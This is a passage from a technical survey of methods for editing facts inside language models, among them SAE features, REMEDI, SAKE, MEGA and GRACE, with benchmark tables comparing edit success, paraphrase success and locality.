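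Suppose the target is the continent of Paris. The tester runs "Tokyo is a large city" and records the features that are supposed to represent the continent. Next comes the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", with those features copied in at the last token of "Paris". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same features copied into "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". This gives two scores:

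- Cause is how often the target attribute changes to the donor's value.
- Isolation is how often the other attributes keep their original values.

The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of the Cause and Isolation scores. If we copied the whole activation from Tokyo, we would expect high Cause and low Isolation, for an overall score of 50% at most.

Huang and colleagues tested several ways of finding features in Llama 2 7B. The table gives overall scores in percent, first for entities left out of training and then for prompts left out of training.

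| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS learns directions from examples of the desired swap, and multi-task DAS also learns from examples of what should stay the same. The neuron method used example swaps to decide which neurons to copy. Huang and colleagues instead used a simple classifier to choose the SAE features, based on how well they predicted the attribute. The SAE's low score could therefore come from its features or from how they were chosen.

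Country and language stayed entangled under all five methods that learned from labelled data, as did latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. For the country attribute, Isolation under multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of 32 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an edit in an early layer may disturb more of a city's other attributes than one in a middle layer.

RAVEL measures whether a method can change one attribute without changing others, which is not always what someone editing a fact wants. A method gets full marks for changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its continent as Europe. Someone who wanted the model to treat Paris as a Japanese city would want the continent to change as well.

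### SAE features against neurons

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) made a fairer comparison by selecting every kind of feature in the same way. For each feature set, they trained a mask that selects which features to copy, aiming to change a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they gave it five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities that it could place in the right country and continent. They also dropped cities whose names take more than one token, which left 40. Every ordered pair of cities, including each city paired with itself, gave one intervention on the country and one on the continent, for 3,200 in total.

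They tested four public SAEs: one from OpenAI, one from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research, which had trained its SAEs partly to preserve the model's output. The table shows the results at layer 5 for changing the country, in percent. The last column shows how much of the model's knowledge of these cities survived when the SAE's unedited reconstruction replaced the activation.

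| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 97 | 49 | 73 | 100 |
| DAS | 98 | 91 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 88 | 53 | 70 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 79 | 48 | 64 | 77 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 66 | 22 | 44 | 84 |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 66 | 22 | 44 | 83 |

Only the OpenAI SAE performed nearly as well as the neurons. At layer 1 it scored slightly higher than the neurons (73 against 71), while one of the Apollo SAEs preserved 1% of the model's knowledge of the cities.

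The neurons' score was not impressive either. To change the country, the mask copied 88% of the neurons from the donor city, and the continent also changed about half the time. The high DAS score is useful mainly because it shows that GPT-2 small does have directions that separate country from continent. The SAEs failed to find these directions, even though the test used the same 40 cities as the training.

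This was a small test of early SAEs on a model from 2019. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Their version of RAVEL used three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. They also trained a mask on 7,000 examples to choose the features and tested the result on another 3,000. A supervised method related to multi-task DAS, used as an upper reference point, scored 0.87.

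Matryoshka SAEs were the best at changing one attribute at a time, as measured by RAVEL, even though they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, using nested subsets of its features, so the smallest subset has to capture broad concepts and the larger ones can add detail.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe feature absorption, a fault that could interfere with fact editing. Because every mention of India implies Asia, an SAE can activate fewer features by learning one for India and another for "Asia, except India". The second may look like an ordinary Asia feature, and an editor might use it to change which continent the model places countries in. The edit would then miss India, and the editor would not see why. In most designs, absorption got worse as the SAE got larger, but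 in Matryoshka SAEs it grew only slightly.

RAVEL scores also improved when more features were active at once, and were best with more than 400 active per token. Researchers normally aim for 20 to 200, partly because sparser features tend to be easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that extreme sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the most interpretable features may not be the easiest to use for editing.

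Good RAVEL scores are hard to interpret, however, because the nearly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested did about as well as fully trained ones. The mask probably accounts for much of this, since it learns from labelled examples and can pick a useful combination out of many mediocre features. If so, a high score means that some combination of features can make the edit, but it is weak evidence that each feature represents a single attribute.

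### Erasing a fact

Switching features off is the simplest of the three operations, and it works well on facts. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each fact, they switched off the most active features or neurons and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell, as a share of its original value.

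| Units switched off | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP layer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Switching off a single feature of the first kind cut the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as switching off a single neuron. This comparison may somewhat overstate the features' effect, because Chen and colleagues switched off a feature by replacing the activation with an SAE reconstruction that lacked it. Some of the drop could therefore come from reconstruction error, which switching off a neuron doesn't introduce.

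These ablations are temporary. To remove private information permanently, Chen and colleagues developed FeatureErase (called FeatureEdit in their preprint), which uses SAE features to choose which weights to edit. It takes the decoder vector of each feature linked to the fact and finds the entries larger than 0.1, each of which corresponds to a neuron in the MLP layer. It then zeroes weights that carry those neurons' output.

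The test used 1,500 invented private facts: 500 phone numbers, 500 home addresses and 500 email addresses, each with a question worded six ways. The researchers finetuned the models on these facts, then tried to remove the facts. The approximate results are below, alongside those of a method that picks neurons directly.

| Score | FeatureErase | Neuron method |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails to give the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
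| Model fails when the question is reworded | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Model still answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |

FeatureErase also disturbed the model's general ability to predict text about a third as much as the neuron method did. Its largest gain was on reworded questions. After the neuron method, about three in four rewordings still got the private answer, so the information was easy to recover. Even after FeatureErase, the original question got the private answer about one time in five, which is too often for protecting privacy. The models had learned these facts through recent finetuning, and facts from pretraining, which may have appeared in many contexts, could be harder to remove.

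### Why installing a fact is harder

Chen and colleagues say that FeatureErase can only erase facts, and that modifying them would need further research into how features map to weights. There are several reasons to expect modifying a fact to be harder than erasing one.

Erasing a phone number is easier than installing one, partly because more outcomes count as success. The phone numbers in the dataset are 555 followed by seven random digits, so there are ten million possibilities. Erasing a number succeeds if the model gets even one digit wrong, and almost any disturbance in the right place will cause that. To install a number, the edit has to make the model produce one particular sequence out of the ten million.

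Installing a fact also requires more information than erasing one. To erase a fact, the editor only needs to know which features or weights to turn down. To install one, the editor also needs a vector that leads later layers to the new object, at a strength that works across different wordings. Switching off the China group in Gemma removed "Beijing" but replaced it with "Madrid", which nobody had chosen.

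Redundancy makes it hard to erase a fact completely, even if lowering the score on one prompt is easy. A model can recall most facts through more than one set of layers, so an erasure has to block every route, or the model may still recall the fact when someone words the question differently. By contrast, a new fact might need only one route that is strong enough to override the rest.

### Features that control whether a fact is used

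Some features affect answers to factual questions without containing any of the facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used SAEs to find features in Gemma 2 that were active for athletes, films, cities and songs the model knew, and others that were active for ones it did not. Amplifying an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about entities it knew, while amplifying a "known" feature made it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

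Amplifying a "known" feature, which signals that the model recognizes a name, will produce a confident answer but not necessarily a correct one. These features can also make a fact look erased when it isn't. If an intervention inadvertently suppresses recognition of a name, the model may decline to answer even though the fact remains intact, and a score that counts failures to answer would record this as a successful erasure.

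Other features influence whether the model relies on its memory or on the prompt. If a passage in the prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model might say the tower is in Rome, following the passage, or in Paris, following its memory. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues introduced SpARE, a method for controlling this choice, in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024). They compared SAE activations from cases where the model followed the passage with those from cases where it followed memory, and selected the features that best distinguished the two. At run time, SpARE removes the features for one behaviour and adds those for the other. In question answering with passages that contradicted the model's memory, it beat earlier methods of steering activations by about 10%, and methods that adjust the output probabilities by about 15%.

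SpARE can make a model more likely to use a new fact given in the prompt. It doesn't store the fact in the model, so the prompt has to include it each time. The adjustment isn't specific to one fact, so it would presumably also make the model more likely to use a false statement elsewhere in the same passage.

### How predictable is feature steering?

Editing a fact with existing features depends on choosing the right ones, and their labels are only partly reliable. Deng and colleagues found that none of the influential feature groups for Spain included a feature whose description mentioned Spain, so they had to identify the groups by switching them off and looking at what changed.

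The best-known test of steering in general is *AxBench*, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It takes concepts from the labels of SAE features in Gemma 2 and tests how well each method makes the model include a given concept in its response to an unrelated instruction. A language model grades the responses on whether they include the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAE features were not competitive with either and also did worse than directions learned from labelled examples.

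In a follow-up from the same year, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov traced part of the problem to the choice of features. They scored each feature by how well it matched patterns in the input and by how clearly it changed the output when amplified. Few features scored highly on both. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, so a feature labelled "Paris" may detect Paris well but do little to make the model output "Paris". When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with supervised methods.

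Both papers tested whether a concept appeared in free text, which is a looser requirement than producing one specific object for one subject. For facts, the choice of feature also depends on which layer is edited. In Gemma 2 2B, eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups appeared only from layer 14 onwards. An edit to the subject can therefore use features that detect it in early layers, but an edit to a single relation may have to use later layers, where the model has begun to represent the relation being asked about.

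## Can a fact be inserted by adding a new direction?

A model has no feature for a fact it never learned, such as Houston being the capital of Texas, so inserting one requires computing a new vector. ROME does this by searching for a target value, which it then builds into the weights. The methods in this section instead change the activations while the model runs. With these methods, the model nearly always produces the new object on simple prompts, but it does much worse when a question uses the new fact as a step towards another answer.

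### Turning a sentence into a vector

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced REMEDI (short for "representation mediation"), which starts from a sentence stating the new fact. To make the footballer Megan Rapinoe a tennis player, it works as follows:

1. Run "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of tennis" through the model and average the activations over the tokens after the name. Call the average u.
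2. Turn u into a direction, v = Mu + b.
3. Run the prompt of interest and, in one layer, add v to the activation at the last token of the name.

The matrix M and the vector b are the same for every fact. Hernandez and colleagues trained them on 5,000 edits from CounterFact, minimising

L = −log p(new object) + λ₁ log p(old object) + λ₂D

where both probabilities come from the model with v added. The first term rewards the new object and the second penalises the old one. D measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer. Without it, the vector might make the model output "tennis" straight after the name. Once trained, REMEDI can produce a vector for a new fact immediately, whereas ROME has to run a new search each time.

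The table shows results on another 5,000 edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. REMEDI added its vectors in layer 1. Edit success is measured with CounterFact's lenient scoring on a prompt not used to build the vector. Consistency compares the model's text about the subject with Wikipedia articles on other things that share the new attribute. Essence compares the model's descriptions of the subject before and after the edit. Higher scores are better in every column.

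| Method | Edit success | Locality | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI's perfect locality score doesn't measure the quality of its vectors. The experimenter's software adds the vector only when the prompt is about the chosen subject, so other prompts are unaffected and even a useless vector would score 100.

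Edits succeeded 99.5% of the time for attributes in REMEDI's training data and 95.5% of the time for other attributes, so M does more than memorise a list of attributes. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL (97%) and Llama 2 13B (98%).

The low essence score means that an edit often changes more about the subject than the one fact. After an edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Venice is a plausible birthplace for an opera composer, but other results were implausible. When REMEDI changed Wiener schnitzel's origin to Japan, the model described it as a Japanese anime series. An edit that made Munich the twin city of London produced "London is a city in Munich, Germany".

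The length of the added vectors may explain some of this damage. On CounterFact, they were substantially longer than the activations they edited, and the edited activation was sometimes more than twice as long as the original. If v is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, their sum points about 18 degrees away from v, so later layers receive mostly the new attribute and little of the subject. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the edited activation may need to be large for later layers to attend to it. They also caution that its length may not be abnormal for the model, because activations differ greatly in length between kinds of text.

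REMEDI's directions also only loosely match the model's own representation of facts. Hernandez and colleagues computed one direction for a true fact and one for a false alternative, then checked which was closer to the model's unedited activation for the subject. They predicted that the model would answer wrongly when the false direction was closer. The correlation between these predictions and the model's errors was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

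### Solving for the direction

One can also calculate a direction without training anything. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations, a model's route from subject to object is close to a linear map:

o ≈ Rs + c

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final activation from which the model reads off the object. They estimated R and c for each relation from eight examples. Changing the object from o to o′ then requires adding

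Δs = R⁻¹(o′ − o)

to the subject. To make the trumpeter Miles Davis a guitarist, for instance, they took o′ from a prompt about Cat Stevens. They replaced the exact inverse with a low-rank one, which ignores the directions that R barely uses and that an exact inverse would magnify. *Linearity of Relation Decoding* was not alone in using this approach: *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) also describes the low-rank inverse as the better choice.

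This worked for only some of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J could correctly name the chief executives of 69 companies. Edits generally succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers, but they tended to succeed less often for relations where the map matched less often (the correlation was 0.84). The answers for the relations that failed tended to be names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible names for one layer to represent linearly.

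Later evidence suggests that more facts are linearly readable than this method found. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answer from the subject's activation. The probes did far better than chance for people, companies, buildings, programming languages and films, and worked best at about 75% of the model's depth. But a probe only tests whether the information is present, and changing that information may not change the model's answer.

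Δs would probably turn other trumpeters into guitarists too, so this method also needs a gate.

### Replacing the vector with a map

REMEDI builds its vector from a single sentence, and a vector that works for one wording may be too weak for another. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel et al., 2025) instead uses many wordings to learn how to change the activation.

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, SAKE has a language model write 100 rewordings of "The Eiffel Tower is located in". It runs each rewording through the model being edited and records the activation just before the answer. These source activations lead to "Paris". SAKE then runs the rewordings again, each preceded by an instruction to avoid the word "Paris" and repeat a sentence ending in "Rome". These runs give the target activations, which the same model produces when it is about to output "Rome".

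The simplest edit would add the difference between the two averages, μₜ − μₛ, to every activation in scope. SAKE fits a map instead:

m(h) = Ah + b, where b = μₜ − Aμₛ

Substituting for b gives m(h) = μₜ + A(h − μₛ). The map moves the average source activation to the average target activation, and A rescales the differences between prompts so that their spread also matches the target's. In one dimension, A would be the target standard deviation divided by the source standard deviation. In many dimensions, A is a matrix, and a formula from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, gives it directly from the two covariance matrices. The inserted vector is m(h) − h, which differs from prompt to prompt.

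SAKE's gate applies the map only if the prompt's embedding lies within a set distance of the average embedding for that edit. Increasing that distance catches more rewordings but also more unrelated prompts. Because each edit has its own map and gate, an editor can withdraw a fact by deleting both.

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on the first 2,000 CounterFact edits. The table gives the results as percentages. Locality is missing for the constant vector because that method used the same gate as SAKE.

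| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Constant vector | 85.1 | 35.5 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 97.0 | 84.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Constant vector | 91.1 | 40.7 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 97.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 68.2 | 93.5 |

Replacing the constant vector with a map more than doubled paraphrase success, probably because SAKE edits the output of the last layer, and only the output matrix comes after that. A constant vector therefore raises the score of "Rome" by the same amount on every prompt, which is too little when "Paris" scores much higher. A map can raise the score more on some prompts than on others.

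Editing so late also makes the new answer hard to reverse. Scialanga and colleagues told the model that the new object was wrong and asked it to reconsider. On two versions of this test, GPT-2 XL kept the new object 99% of the time with SAKE, compared with 33% and 14% with ROME. The objection has already had its effect by the time SAKE changes the activation, so it is unlikely to undo the edit. SAKE would probably override a legitimate correction for the same reason.

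The drawback of making the edit at the last layer is that no later layer can work out the new fact's consequences, such as that the Eiffel Tower is now in Italy. SAKE deals with this by including such consequences among the prompts used to fit the map, so someone has to list them in advance. Scialanga and colleagues add that the method can't easily handle reversed facts, where the question gives the object and asks for the subject.

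### Does it help to know where the fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT would edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more often at layers with a strong tracing effect.

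Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's scores averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of one. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but not where an edit can change the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, even though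 only some do.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can work in a layer that does not store the fact. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an MLP layer has two neurons and the matrix W multiplies the first by zero, so only the second affects the rest of the model. The neurons' values are (2, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (0, 1) for the Colosseum, so the landmarks differ only in the neuron that has no effect.

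If we replace the tower's component along the direction halfway between the two neurons, (1, 1)/√2, with the Colosseum's, the tower's values become (1, 0). Later layers respond because the second neuron has changed from 1 to 0, even though this neuron never carried any information about the landmark. Copying both values from the Colosseum would give (0, 1), a change that later layers can't detect.

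Makelov and colleagues found directions like this that changed a model's factual answers. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that W ignores, and copying the layer's whole activation did almost nothing. They also found that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL were nearly equivalent to a change along one such direction. ROME can therefore open a route through a layer that the model was not using for that fact. This is acceptable in an edit, which is meant to change the model, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

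### Looking at the model after an edit

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) respond to Hase's result by studying which parts of the model support the new answer after a successful edit, rather than where the old fact was stored. They tested GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT, finetuning and an in-context method that states the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples. For each method they analysed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits.

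Their analysis gives every attention and MLP output a score for each possible answer y:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the component adds its output c, and the model's output matrix converts h and h + c into probabilities. If adding an attention output raises the probability of "Rome" from 5% to 20%, that output scores log 4, or about 1.4. Subtracting the same component's score in the unedited model shows how the edit changed its contribution.

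The four methods had similar effects. Attention in the middle and late layers did the most to promote the new object, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. The MLP layers contributed little to promoting the new object in GPT-2 XL and modestly in Llama 2.

The scores attribute ROME's edits to attention, even though ROME changes an MLP layer, because they cover only the last token of the prompt. ROME writes its new value at the subject, and attention has to carry that information to the last token, as it does when a model recalls a fact normally. The analysis therefore identifies where the new answer arrives rather than where the edit put it. That is still useful for a method that intervenes at the end of the prompt.

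### Steering many layers at once

Cao and colleagues used these findings to develop MEGA (mechanism-guided activation steering). MEGA uses the same kind of map and gate as SAKE, but applies a map at each of many middle and late layers. In each layer, it changes the residual stream just after attention adds its output and before the MLP layer. It fits the maps in a reduced 512-dimensional space, which the researchers found more stable than using the full activation.

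The experiments tested 120 CounterFact edits on each model, one at a time. MEGA edited layers 15–40 of GPT-2 XL and layers 13–31 of Llama 2 7B, counting from zero.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
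| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

MEGA most clearly improves paraphrase success. Its locality seems to depend mainly on the gate. In Llama 2, locality was 0.888 for every variant tested, including one that steered the MLP outputs and never produced the new object on the edited prompt. Probably about 11% of the unrelated prompts passed the gate, and steering then changed the answer with every variant.

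The comparison between layers only partly supports the attribution analysis. Steering early layers of GPT-2 XL worked badly, and steering MLP outputs failed everywhere, as the analysis would suggest. When Cao and colleagues steered attention outputs alone, the middle layers also mattered, with edit success of 0.98 in layers 15–40 but only 0.23 in layers 31–47. For the version of MEGA that they recommend, however, layers 31–47 did just as well as 15–40 (both averaged 0.958 across five scores), so editing only the late layers would have worked equally well on this test. The published scores may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they come from the best window of layers for each model and dataset.

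MEGA did much worse on a second set of 120 edits, from the part of the RippleEdits benchmark that covers well-known subjects. RippleEdits tests the consequences of an edit. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, one type of multi-step question is "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?", which requires a fact about the new object, the sibling. The other type refers to Prince indirectly, as in "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" The last column of the table shows how often other facts about the subject, such as who Prince's mother is, stayed the same.

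| Model | Method | Edit success | Fact about the new object | Indirect reference | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEGA | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEGA | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

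On Llama 2, MEGA scored only 0.07 and 0.25 on the two multi-step tests, which each covered 73 of the 120 edits. It also preserved fewer of the subject's other facts than ROME. A gate based on distance between prompts is likely to have this weakness, because a question about Prince's mother is similar to one about Prince's sibling.

Even the higher multi-step scores may depend more on the prompts used to prepare the edit than on the model's reasoning. Scialanga and colleagues reported 0.44 for SAKE on the first multi-step test with Llama 2, far above the 0.13 that Cao and colleagues later measured. Scialanga and colleagues fitted each map with around 50 prompts about the edit's consequences, while Cao and colleagues used 10. For GPT-2 XL, where both used 10, the scores were much closer (0.50 and 0.60). The comparison is rough because the two papers tested different numbers of edits, but it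 suggests that SAKE does well on consequences mainly when enough of them are supplied beforehand.

The MEGA experiments used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Llama 2, from 2023, both far less capable than current models. REMEDI's results suggest that a model's ability can affect how much an edit helps. When GPT-J had to name a person's occupation after reading a sentence from their biography, REMEDI raised its accuracy from 55% to 71%. Llama 2 13B already scored 71% on that task, and REMEDI added only one percentage point.

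Cao and colleagues also leave large numbers of simultaneous edits to future work. With many facts in place, each gate would have to reject prompts meant for any of the others. Storage could also become a problem. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a full SAKE matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, and a thousand of these matrices would contain more than twice as many numbers as the model itself. Compression should reduce this a great deal, because a few hundred example activations can't determine millions of independent values.

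## Can a lookup table be attached to a finished model?

SAKE and MEGA store a gate and at least one matrix for every edit. A lookup table can store just two vectors per edit, one to identify the prompt and one to produce the new answer. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) added such a table to trained models and used it to make over a thousand edits in a row without changing any weights. In later tests, GRACE gave the new answer to the edited prompt but often failed on rewordings.

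### How GRACE works

GRACE attaches to a single layer. Each entry in its table, or codebook, has three parts:

- The key is the activation that enters the layer when the model processes the edited prompt.
- The value is a vector that, as the layer's output, makes the model give the new answer. GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent.
- The radius sets how close another activation must be to the key to count as a match.

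When a new activation x arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ and compares the distance with that entry's radius εᵢ:

output = vᵢ if ‖x − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, otherwise f(x)

Here f is the original layer. The gate is therefore always 0 or 1, and the inserted vector is vᵢ − f(x). In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

Later tests on Llama 2 7B attached GRACE to the second matrix of an MLP layer. Each key is then the 11,008 coefficients that enter the matrix, and each value replaces the 4,096 numbers the layer would have written to the residual stream. An entry also stores a radius, which brings it to 15,105 numbers, about a thousandth as many as in a full SAKE matrix.

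As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two dimensions and the codebook has two entries, each with a radius of 1. The key for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" is (4, 1), and its value produces "Rome". The key for "The capital of Texas is" is (1, 3), and its value produces "Houston". Three other prompts then give these results:

| Prompt | Activation | Distance to tower key | Distance to Texas key | Answer |
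|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in | (4.3, 1.4) | 0.50 | 3.67 | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to | (3.2, 2.6) | 1.79 | 2.24 | Paris |
| The Louvre is located in | (4, 2.5) | 1.50 | 3.04 | Paris |

The first rewording falls inside the radius around the tower's key and gets the new answer. The second falls outside, so the model runs unchanged and gives the old one. A radius of 2 would cover both rewordings, but it would also make the model say that the Louvre is in Rome. No radius gets all three prompts right, because the Louvre prompt, which shares most of its words with the edited prompt, is closer to the key than the second rewording.

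### Adding, expanding and splitting entries

For each new edit, GRACE measures the distance d from the new activation to the nearest key. What it does next depends on d, on that key's radius and on the starting radius for new entries:

- If d is greater than the two radii combined, GRACE adds a new entry.
- If d is smaller and the nearest entry already gives the desired answer, GRACE expands that entry's radius.
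- If d is smaller and the answers differ, GRACE splits the space between them. It adds a new entry and sets both radii to d/2.

In the example, the keys for the tower and Texas are 3.6 apart, so they get separate entries. Suppose a user reports the second rewording as an error and asks for "Rome". Its key is 1.79 from the tower's, which is less than 2, and the tower's entry has the same answer, so GRACE expands that entry's radius from 1 to 2. The model then also answers "Rome" for the Louvre. Correcting the Louvre back to "Paris" splits the entry, leaving the tower and the Louvre each with a radius of 0.75. The second rewording is outside the tower's radius again, so the user's earlier correction is lost.

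### How well GRACE holds up

Hartvigsen and colleagues first tested GRACE on small models. They made 1,000 edits from ZsRE to T5, a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. Because edits with the same answer can share an entry, the codebook needed only 137 entries. After editing, the model scored 0.96 on the edited questions. Its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

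In GPT-2 XL, "Aging with GRACE" used a lookup table to replace 1,392 inaccurate sentences from biographies. Nearly every sentence was unique, so the table needed 1,341 entries. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability, fell from 132.7 to 7.1 on the corrected sentences and stayed at about 16 on ordinary web text. After the same edits with ROME, it was 103.8 on the corrected sentences and 30.3 on the web text.

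*Navigating the Dual Facets* (Lin, Beigi and colleagues, 2024), an independent evaluation, made 100 ZsRE edits to Llama 2 7B. With GRACE, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions but only 30.2% of the rewordings. Its average score on eight general benchmarks stayed at 32.7, whereas ROME reduced it to 18.3 and MEMIT to 3.1.

Lin and colleagues then varied the radius, editing layer 20 instead of layer 30. The last three columns of the table show scores on general benchmarks.

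| Radius | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Common sense | Multilingual questions | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 98 | 45.0 | 44.1 | 23.0 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 99 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 98 | 97.3 | 12.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The widest radius matched nearly every rewording, but it also matched so many unrelated prompts that the model could no longer write working code. The right radius also depends on the layer. A radius of 10 did little harm to the coding score in layers 20 and 30 but reduced it to zero in layer 10, probably because activations in early layers differ less from one prompt to another.

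Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had less success with a wide radius in *WISE*. They tried starting radii from 1 to 500 in Llama 2 7B, and paraphrase success stayed low with all of them. Repeated splits shrank the radii exponentially, so a large starting value soon stopped mattering. The two papers edited different layers, which may explain the different results. Neither found a radius that handled rewordings well and also protected unrelated answers.

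Judging by their figures, some rewordings also seem to match the wrong entry. The unedited model already gave the target answer to about 36% of the ZsRE questions. GRACE's paraphrase success was also 36% after one edit, so the edit had apparently not helped with rewordings. It fell to 8% after 1,000 edits. A reworded question that matches no entry should get the model's original answer, so failed matches alone are unlikely to explain a score this far below 36%.

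Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the activation at the last token poorly represents what a prompt means. Unlike a memory trained with the model, GRACE has to use activations that the model learned for predicting the next token, and two questions with the same meaning may not have similar activations.

The problem persists in recent tests on models that take both images and text. In *CRANE* (2026), GRACE answered 91.2% of edited queries correctly, but only 0.2% when they were reworded. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) found that the best radius differed by orders of magnitude between models.

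BalancEdit, one of the methods tested, sets a separate radius for each edit, based on the distances to a rewording that should match and a blank image that should not. It had the best overall score on most models, but an edit made on a scan with one medical finding rarely carried over to scans showing that finding alongside others.

### One neuron for each mistake

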